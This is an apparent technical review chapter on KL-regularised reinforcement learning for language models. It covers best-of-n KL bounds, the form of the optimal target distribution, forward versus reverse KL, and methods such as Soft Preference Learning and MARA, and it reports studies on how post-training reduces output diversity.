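The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from its reference model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, the reference produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward prefers 1. Always producing 1 gives a KL of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so best-of-n can never exceed that, whereas the formula gives 1.40 for n = 10 and keeps growing with n. If every output has its own score and none has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact for long texts with distinct scores, because each text has a very small probability.

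Mroueh derived the same bound from the data-processing inequality and extended it to rewards that can give several outputs the same score. Such ties matter when a reward responds only to meaning. Suppose the holiday assistant's reward ranks the ten places and ignores the wording, with ties broken at random:

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) | Effective number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
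| 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 | 1.0 |

Choosing the best of 16 answers is mild optimisation by the standards of this research, but it already removes most of the variety. Beyond 64 answers, the true KL barely grows because almost no variety of place remains.

### KL in real training runs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they optimised GPT-3 models against learned reward models using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n reached a KL of about 6 nats with n up to 1,000, and about 10 nats in a later test with n up to 60,000. Both figures come from the standard formula, which gives an upper bound. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable gain in reward. Without a penalty, its KL grew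 roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

A budget of 6 nats would let the trained model do in every answer something the reference does once in 400 answers, and 10 nats would allow the same for something the reference does once in 22,000. Both budgets are well above the 2.30 nats at which the holiday assistant's guarantee becomes empty.

How a policy's behaviour changes within a KL budget also depends on how it was optimised. For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, a budget of 6 nats allows a frequency of up to 48%. Best-of-1,000 reaches at most 0.1%, because it can produce the event only if it occurs among the 1,000 samples. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and note that small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small budget.

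Recent figures are harder to put on the same scale, partly because outputs are now much longer. If a model collapsed from ten equally likely methods to one, per-token KL would rise by 0.00023 nats over a 10,000-token answer. That is about as large as the routine discrepancy between the sampling and training copies of the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Meng and colleagues did not report KL, but their token counts give a rough order of magnitude. If each of the 38 decisive SimpleRL tokens had gone from a probability of 0.5 to near certainty, the total KL would be about 26 nats, or 0.026 nats per token over an answer of about 1,000 tokens. These probabilities are only illustrative, though at positions with large changes the trained model's most likely token was usually already among the original model's top three. Promoting a token that is already likely adds little KL, so a modest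 budget allows many such changes.

### Protection against improbable text

The strongest guarantee is that a finite KL budget forbids any output the reference can't produce. If the reference gives an output zero probability and the policy gives it any positive probability, the KL is infinite. But ordinary language models give every token some probability, so true zeros arise only from added restrictions, such as a filter that blocks certain tokens.

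KL also protects strongly against text that is improbable at every step. Suppose tokens that don't fit the context make up 1% of the reference's probability at each position. A run of 100 such tokens then has a probability of 10^−200. A budget of 2 nats limits such runs to less than 0.5% of answers, and even 50 nats would limit them to about 11%. A KL penalty can therefore keep text coherent while doing little to stop a policy from narrowing its choice among plausible answers.

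Both guarantees are relative to the reference policy, which may itself be an imperfect copy of the people whose writing it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a copy doesn't ensure staying close to the people. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the reference gives it a probability of 1% because its training data can't rule it out. A policy identical to the reference uses none of the KL budget, yet its KL from the people's behaviour is infinite. With a budget of 2 nats, a policy could take that action in 58% of its answers.

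## What the ideal solution of KL-regularised training looks like

A KL budget limits how far a policy can move from the reference policy, but the direction depends on the reward. When training subtracts a KL penalty with weight β from the reward, the reward, the reference policy and β together determine a single best policy, called the target distribution. Outputs with equal reward have the same relative probabilities in the target as in the reference. Where rewards differ, commonly used values of β put almost all of the target's probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

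### Deriving the target distribution

For one prompt, with a KL penalty and no separate entropy bonus, the objective is J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀). Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

As in the earlier derivation for an entropy bonus, π* is therefore the unique optimum. Suppose the reference recommends Lisbon 60% of the time, Porto 30% and Kyoto 10%, and that Kyoto earns a reward of 1.1 while the others earn 1.0:

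| Policy | Lisbon | Porto | Kyoto | Effective number of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 |
| Target, β = 1 | 59.4% | 29.7% | 10.9% | 2.49 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 2.80 |
| Target, β = 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 1.00 |

At β = 0.1 the target is more varied than the reference, because the reward is highest for Kyoto, the rarest place under the reference. At β = 0.01 almost all the probability is on Kyoto. Lisbon stays twice as likely as Porto.

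The target's probability for a meaning class c is the sum of its probabilities for the outputs in c. This sum is proportional to p₀(c), the reference's probability for the class, times the average of exp(R/β) over outputs in the class, weighted by their reference probabilities. If the reward depends only on meaning, the number of phrasings has no effect beyond its contribution to p₀(c), unlike under an entropy bonus.

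If wording also affects the reward, a few rare, high-scoring wordings can determine which meaning is most common. Suppose the reference recommends Lisbon and Kyoto equally often. Every Lisbon answer earns 1.00, while 99% of Kyoto answers earn 0.98 and the other 1% earn 1.05. With β = 0.01, the target recommends Kyoto 62% of the time, even though the reference's Kyoto answers earn less on average than its Lisbon answers, and 92% of the target's Kyoto answers use those rare wordings.

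### The target as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence and the target as the posterior. Their derivation assumes rewards are never positive, so exp(R(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that output y is acceptable. Conditioning the reference on the output being acceptable then gives the target for β = 1.

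In this account, the KL penalty prevents collapse. A policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the best output, or splits it in any proportions among outputs that tie for best. This would be true even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward model, because the objective does not reward variety. Korbak and colleagues add that reward maximisation without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods that fit a target distribution without maximising reward work well.

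Some tasks, such as translation, may need only a single best answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is still useful for these tasks, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

The paper acknowledges that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β, yet β determines how strongly the prior influences the solution. Since exp(R/β) is exp(R) raised to the power 1/β, a β of 0.001 amounts to counting the same evidence 1,000 times. One reviewer's slight preference for Kyoto would count as much as the same slight preference from 1,000 independent reviewers. Resetting the reference compounds the effect. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 stretches of training had reached its target, the final policy would be the target for the original reference with β divided by 26.

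### The odds between two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same target and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Dividing the target probability of one output by that of another cancels Z:

ln( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = ln( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) )/β.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their odds in the ideal solution depend only on the reward gap and β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better answer is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. The odds stay within ten to one only if the rewards differ by at most β ln 10 ≈ 0.0023. An entropy bonus of the same weight is equally sensitive to reward gaps.

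The losing answer still has a positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the regularisation prevents mode collapse. But an answer with a probability of 10^−43 would almost certainly not appear in a trillion samples, so this guarantee doesn't help a user who wants variety.

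When two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its reference value for any β above zero. If the reference proves a theorem by induction 15 times as often as by a drawing, so does the target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, since the target never makes a rare correct answer more likely than an equally rewarded common one. But it can't explain a loss of variety relative to the reference, because when a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, the target has exactly the reference's distribution over methods among correct answers.

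When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, a single value of β makes the two answers equally likely. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a better one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

At β = 0.15 the familiar answer is slightly more likely, by 1.3 to 1. At 0.10 the better answer is more likely by 1.8 to 1, and at 0.01 by about ten billion to one. Making a third answer as likely as either of these two would generally require a different β, and so would equalising a pair of answers to another prompt. Tuning one coefficient for a whole training run therefore cannot keep all good answers equally likely.

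### Why forward KL is not a simple fix

GX-Chen and colleagues show why the usual intuition that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mode-covering doesn't carry over to KL-regularised training. That intuition, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives, would suggest replacing the penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) with KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so minimising reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A distribution flexible enough to match both peaks reaches zero divergence in either direction. Language models are very flexible, so whether the exact optimum has several peaks depends on whether the target does.

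Swapping the penalty also changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, and a reference that can produce some of the highest-scoring outputs, the optimum is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference proportions. For two equally familiar answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and β = 0.001, the optimum is 99.5% to 0.5%. That is far less extreme than 10^43 to one, but the effective number of answers is still only 1.03.

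A forward KL penalty also lacks the reverse penalty's protection against improbable text. Suppose every coherent answer gets a reward of 0.9, and a string of gibberish with reference probability 10^−200 gets 1.0 because of a flaw in the reward model. With β = 0.001, the optimal policy under forward KL produces the gibberish about 99% of the time. Under reverse KL, the gibberish has a probability of about 10^−157.

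GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, training with a forward KL penalty does not minimise the forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising the forward KL to π* would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which are hard to obtain. Methods that keep high-reward samples and fine-tune on them approximate this.

Other researchers think the direction of the KL matters more. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises a reverse KL to its target. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the choice of divergence a neglected key to preventing this loss. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a small model trained on mathematics kept higher entropy with a forward KL penalty than with a reverse one, but performed better with the reverse penalty.

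These findings concern training that stops before the exact optimum. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so once the policy stops producing a method, its samples contain nothing that would bring that method back. The final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) acknowledges that the regulariser both shapes the target and determines which divergence training implicitly minimises.

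### How an 80/20 preference becomes near-certainty

Preference training has its own version of the exponential effect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider people choosing between two answers, a share p of whom prefer the first. A standard reward model, fitted to their choices, learns a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the reference finds the answers equally likely, the target odds are

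( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the odds are 4^10, or about a million to one, so an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2. The same happens when the choice is between two synonyms. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum, so the result holds there too.

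Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty's double role as an entropy bonus and a pull towards text the reference finds likely, with β weighting both. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, here λ:

E[R(y)] + λ H(π) + β E[ln π₀(y)].

The last term is minus β times the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's outputs. In the notation of the full objective given earlier, λ equals α + β, so the method amounts to a KL penalty plus a large entropy bonus. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/λ) exp(R(y)/λ).

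With λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the 80/20 preference stays at 80/20. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would also preserve it, but would keep the reference's full influence. If the reference gave the popular answer a probability of only 10%, the KL target would give it 31%, whereas Soft Preference Learning with λ = 1 and β = 0.1 would give it 76%. Smaller increases in λ have little effect in this example, where doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 only lowers the popular answer's probability from 99.9999% to 99.9%.

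Soft Preference Learning resembles raising the temperature when sampling. Ordinary temperature t raises each next-token probability to the power 1/t and renormalises at every position. Soft Preference Learning targets a distribution that takes the probability of each whole output under the DPO optimum, raises it to the power β/λ, and renormalises once. Slocum and colleagues call λ/β a global temperature and point out that it preserves the ranking of outputs by probability, while token-level temperature may not.

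Text can still become incoherent when the ranking is preserved. Suppose that at each position, one suitable token has probability 0.99 and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, regardless of what came before. Token-level and global temperature then give the same distribution. The suitable token's probability falls to 24% at a temperature of 2 and to 0.3% at 11. Almost every sample is then nonsense, even though the correct text remains the most likely output.

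Raising the global temperature also shifts probability towards meanings with more phrasings. If two meanings are equally likely under the DPO optimum, but one has 1,000 equally likely phrasings and the other has 10, a global temperature of 2 gives the first meaning 91% of their combined probability.

In tests by Slocum and colleagues, the output of Soft Preference Learning was never mostly nonsense, even at a global temperature of 11. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preference pairs and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They then paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, which included embedding distance and a language model's ratings of logical disagreement and variety of content. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings. In six of them, it also beat three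 methods that drop unlikely tokens during sampling.

More varied samples also helped on the hardest school mathematics problems, where Soft Preference Learning found a correct answer within 128 attempts 10% more often than DPO and 4% more often than DPO with a raised temperature. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, where entropy applies directly to meaning, models trained at higher global temperatures were less overconfident at similar accuracy.

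### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the KL penalty in place and correct the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good answers. Within each batch it chooses as anchor, z, the good answer with the highest reference probability. Every good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β( ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y) ),

and the rest keep their original rewards. The added amount cancels the reference's preference, so every good output has the same probability in the target. In the earlier example with β = 0.01, suppose Lisbon, Porto and Kyoto all pass the threshold and Lisbon is the anchor. Porto's reward becomes 1.007 and Kyoto's 1.018, and the target recommends each place a third of the time.

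For longer text, giving every good output equal probability favours meanings that can be phrased in more acceptable ways, as an entropy bonus does. Under MARA, the reference also no longer keeps strange outputs improbable if they score above the threshold, which is risky if the reward model has exploitable errors.

The simplest test, which avoids both problems, had Qwen2.5-3B pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one of the runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

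The open-ended chat experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and sampled ten answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. Here MARA modifies RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

| Training | Reward from a separate model | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
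| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised the number of functionally distinct answers, but embedding diversity stayed below that of the untrained model and was no higher than with GRPO. Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only MARA's forward KL version stands out, about two standard errors above RLOO. Ordinary training had hardly reduced the count, so this was a weak test of whether MARA prevents collapse.

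A drug-discovery experiment compared MARA with REINVENT, a leading method, on generating molecules predicted to bind a protein and be possible to synthesise. MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered two tasks, two score thresholds and three settings. In one comparison, with a budget of 10,000 reward calculations, MARA found an average of 6,834 and REINVENT 6,569. The two methods scored about the same on broader measures of structural variety, so MARA's gain was mainly in the number of molecules.

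### Does the KL penalty cause the collapse?

Korbak and colleagues say the KL penalty prevents collapse, while Slocum and colleagues say it causes collapse, though both use the same target distribution. Setting β to zero removes the penalty and leaves only the highest-scoring outputs, so training without it would not increase diversity. Slocum and colleagues object instead that one coefficient controls both entropy and how closely the model stays to the reference. A developer who lowers β to increase reward also weakens the only term that favours variety.

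GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise reward scale and weak regularisation, which are equivalent because reward and β affect the target only through their ratio, R/β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GRPO rescales rewards when it divides by the standard deviation within each group. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, this magnifies their differences a hundredfold, even if those differences are mostly noise.

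*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so that the policy ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A KL penalty then only controls how close the policy stays to its reference. Like the other analyses, the paper attributes the concentration to reward gaps.

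In theory, a stronger KL penalty should reduce the concentration caused by reward gaps, but Kirk and colleagues found that per-input diversity fell when they increased the penalty. The desirable amount of concentration depends on what the reward gaps mean. If 20% of people hold a different opinion, answers meant to represent the public should sometimes reflect it. If the disagreement comes from careless labelling, favouring the majority removes errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their training data, probably in large part because of noise.

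### Does training reach the target?

Finite training usually does not reach the extreme odds in the formula. In an idealised process with no KL penalty, each step multiplies an output's probability by exp(ηR(y)) and renormalises, where η is the step size. After T steps, the policy equals the KL target for β = 1/(ηT), so stopping early acts like a KL penalty. With η = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the odds reach e^10, about 22,000 to one, which is far below e^100, though few users would notice the difference.

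Soft Preference Learning's output stays coherent at a global temperature of 11, which also suggests that training stopped far from the exact optimum. DPO-style training adjusts probabilities on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it may never raise the probability of the many nonsense strings that the optimum would include.

When rewards are equal, however, real training can produce less diverse output than the target distribution would. In the one-or-two test, the target keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, which favoured 1, but some runs ended up giving only 2. Random drift can explain those runs, which the formula does not account for.

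In their analysis of this drift, Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update preserves the proportions among correct answers. Real updates use small samples, which can shift those proportions. If two methods are equally likely but a batch happens to contain more of one, the update increases that method's share, and the next batch starts from the new proportions. Suppose a 50/50 split becomes 60/40 or 40/60 with equal probability. Each method's expected share is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. Over many steps, one method can disappear by chance. A KL penalty counteracts the drift, but only weakly when β is small.

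To test the theory, Huang and colleagues gave every output a reward of −1, which tends to make the most common outputs less likely. Entropy still fell, as they had predicted. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does, makes updates less noisy. It also slowed the loss of entropy.

The choice of KL estimator also makes actual training differ from the stated objective, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that this choice varies in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some versions of GRPO may have accidentally penalised the forward KL, which would also change the target of those versions.

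Huang and colleagues propose penalising only the drift. Their conditional KL compares the policy and the reference among correct answers, so it does not penalise the policy for becoming correct more often. For each correct sample, the method takes ln π − ln π₀, subtracts the average over correct samples for that prompt, and penalises the remainder. Incorrect samples incur no penalty. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, a conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. By the data-processing inequality, a small conditional KL also limits how much the mix of solution methods among correct answers can change, however much accuracy improves.

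## How much diversity preference and reasoning training remove

Post-training usually makes a model's answers less varied, but the measured drop in diversity ranges from about 7% to about two thirds within a single model family. Much of this variation depends on the training data and the kind of training. The effect of the KL penalty is less predictable than the formula for the target distribution suggests, and in the best-known experiment a stronger penalty coincided with less diversity.

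### Summaries before and after RLHF

In the founding study, Kirk and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF starting from the fine-tuned model (using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05), and best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model with the same reward model as RLHF.

Across 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, the RLHF model's outputs were much less varied than the fine-tuned model's on both n-gram diversity and embedding distance. The gap was small between summaries of different posts. NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully in either setting. It is based on contradictions, and faithful summaries of one post seldom contradict each other, so there may have been little to detect. OPT models of several sizes showed the same trends.

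Best-of-16 summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the fine-tuned model's on the n-gram and embedding measures. The reward model alone therefore can't explain the drop in diversity across posts, and something in the reinforcement learning must contribute. This comparison doesn't cover summaries of the same post, where the loss was larger.

RLHF also improved quality. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF model's summaries above the fine-tuned model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles that the model had not trained on. In early tests on instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity, but they suspected that their measures don't suit long answers. The original evidence that RLHF reduces diversity therefore comes from short summaries.

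### Why a stronger KL penalty might reduce diversity

Kirk and colleagues also trained the summariser with KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher coefficients generally made the summaries worse, as expected, but also less varied.

By contrast, a higher coefficient generally makes the target distribution more varied, because it weakens the effect of reward gaps. If the fine-tuned model gives two summaries equal probability and their rewards differ by 1 unit, the target makes the better one about 500 million times as likely at a coefficient of 0.05, but only 2.7 times as likely at 1.0. With an infinitely strong penalty, the target is the fine-tuned model, whose summaries were far more varied than the RLHF model's. A weaker penalty can sometimes make the target more varied, as when the reward favours a rare destination such as Kyoto, but that doesn't easily explain why a strongly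 penalised policy would be much less varied than its reference.

Other experiments agree better with the theory. A KL penalty recovered some of the variety that Tan and colleagues' image models had lost, and Huang and colleagues found that KL penalties helped preserve the mix of correct answers in mathematics.

The most likely explanation is that Kirk and colleagues' training did not reach its target. PPO applies the penalty by subtracting β ln(π/π₀) from each sample's reward. The log-ratio ln(π/π₀) averages to the KL divergence but varies widely between samples. The training code also rescales the advantages to a standard spread. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and log-ratios have an independent standard deviation of 3 nats. With β at 0.05, the penalty has a standard deviation of only 0.15, so the reward mostly determines the updates. With β at 1.0, the penalty contributes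 90% of the variance. On average it still moves the policy towards the reference, but much of its effect in any one batch is noise, and random updates tend to lower entropy, as Huang and colleagues showed.

The shared network is another possible cause. PPO trains a value function to predict future reward. Here the value function used the same layers as the policy, with an output layer that started from random weights. A large penalty makes the value function's target more erratic, and learning to predict it changes layers the policy needs for writing summaries. The learning rate may also matter. Kirk and colleagues chose the second-highest of the five rates they tried, and a rate that works with a weak penalty could be too high with a strong one.

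These explanations are conjectures, and we can't distinguish between them using the sweep. Its error bars describe variation between posts, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. The sweep is good evidence that a developer can't count on a higher coefficient to preserve diversity, but weak evidence that KL regularisation itself destroys it.

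### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Earlier studies attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work that points to the reward stage in creative tasks (O'Mahony and colleagues), DPO in storytelling (Peeperkorn and colleagues), and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning (Dang and colleagues). In the experiment with colours and words, Murthy and colleagues found that preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than versions with only instruction tuning.

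Karouzos and colleagues measured each stage in Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million step-by-step solutions written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models started from Think's fine-tuned version, then trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources before going through the same two stages. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. None of the reinforcement learning used a KL penalty.

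The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and removed any reasoning that came before the final answer. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
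| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate two teachers, before any reward or KL penalty was applied. A KL penalty in a later stage would normally use the fine-tuned model as its reference, so it would keep the policy close to the narrowed distribution. The Instruct figure of −38 is a partial recovery, because those models started from the version that had lost 62%. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left.

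The outputs lost diversity in meaning rather than wording. In the Think model's stories, n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only n-gram diversity would have concluded that the stories had become more diverse. Across all tasks, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Instruct inherits from Think and the two differ in more than their data sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data. RL-Zero's 93% also comes with much weaker performance. Its versions answered 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think. In story writing they were about as diverse as the base model but won only half of the comparisons against it, while Think and Instruct won more than 97%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the KL penalty lets a policy rediscover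 lost diversity, but they had no run with the penalty for comparison.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. It also reports a result by Liu that fits Instruct better than Think. Supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, and afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, every answer had the same meaning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can instead be more varied than the distribution they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

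### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Preference data can narrow a model's output even if optimisation works perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar, predictable text and that reward models learn this preference. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

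They model the reward as

R(y) = R₀(y) + w ln π₀(y),

where R₀ is the answer's true quality and w is the weight of familiarity. The fitted w was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B measured familiarity and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, both clearly above zero. Part of this may be legitimate, since a more probable answer can also be clearer, and a correctness rating doesn't capture clarity.

Putting this reward into the formula for the target distribution gives

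π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + w/β) exp(R₀(y)/β).

Because the exponent is above 1, answers of equal quality no longer keep their reference proportions, and common answers gain share while rare ones lose it. Suppose the reference recommends Lisbon 60% of the time, Porto 30% and Kyoto 10%, and all three are equally good. If w/β is 1, the target recommends them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, and the effective number of places falls from 2.45 to 1.81. If β is one fifth as large, Lisbon gets more than 98% and the effective number falls to 1.08.

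A stronger KL penalty reduces this effect, because w/β shrinks as β grows. So even with biased raters, theory predicts the opposite of the trend in Kirk and colleagues' sweep. But no finite β removes the bias completely, and an infinite β would keep the policy from learning anything. Correcting the reward addresses the cause more directly.

### Variety among good answers

A base model gets part of its variety from mistakes. Shypula and colleagues compared base, fine-tuned, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity when only valid programs counted toward the score, because they produced many more valid programs. But those valid programs varied less in what they did.

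Which result matters depends on how many samples the user can generate. With only 32, the tuned model is the better choice for getting many different working programs, but a less tuned one may give more variety if the user can easily generate more and discard the failures. The comparisons also used released models, which differ in training data as well as training method.

Tuning also affected programs and stories differently. In stories, it was associated with more varied wording. In programs, it was associated with less varied wording and syntax but no overall loss in the number of useful behaviours, which is the reverse of what one would expect from an entropy bonus.

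Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss in diversity remains when only correct answers are counted. On a benchmark of precise writing instructions, 83% of the fall in embedding diversity remained. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming benchmarks, although the trained models' correct programs were still more alike by a measure of program structure.

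The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of a common way to improve accuracy, which is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. With 16 samples on school mathematics problems, this voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had less room to improve. But of two models that each scored about 49% on algebra problems with a single answer, the one with twice the diversity among correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

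### Disputes over pass@k in RLVR

RLVR often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues (2025) took this as evidence that RLVR doesn't let a model solve problems its base model can't. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, arguing that training adds new abilities early, but that most of its updates then go to problems the model can already solve.

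The argument rests on how quickly pass@k saturates. For a problem with success probability p, the benefit of a small increase in p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

Training typically samples eight answers per problem, and a single correct one suggests that p, the probability of a correct answer, is about 1/8. At that value, pass@256 already differs from 1 by only about 10^−15, so more training on the problem can't raise it noticeably. More training still raises pass@1, but it also concentrates the policy on the solutions it samples most.

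One success in eight attempts does not prove that a problem is safe. A problem with a success probability of p = 0.002 per attempt has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in eight, but its pass@256 is only 40%. Chen and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the values of p that fit the observed results. Problems with no success in eight attempts still account for about 97% of the total potential benefit.

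Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems) without a KL penalty. After epoch 5, accuracy on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems lowered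 it.

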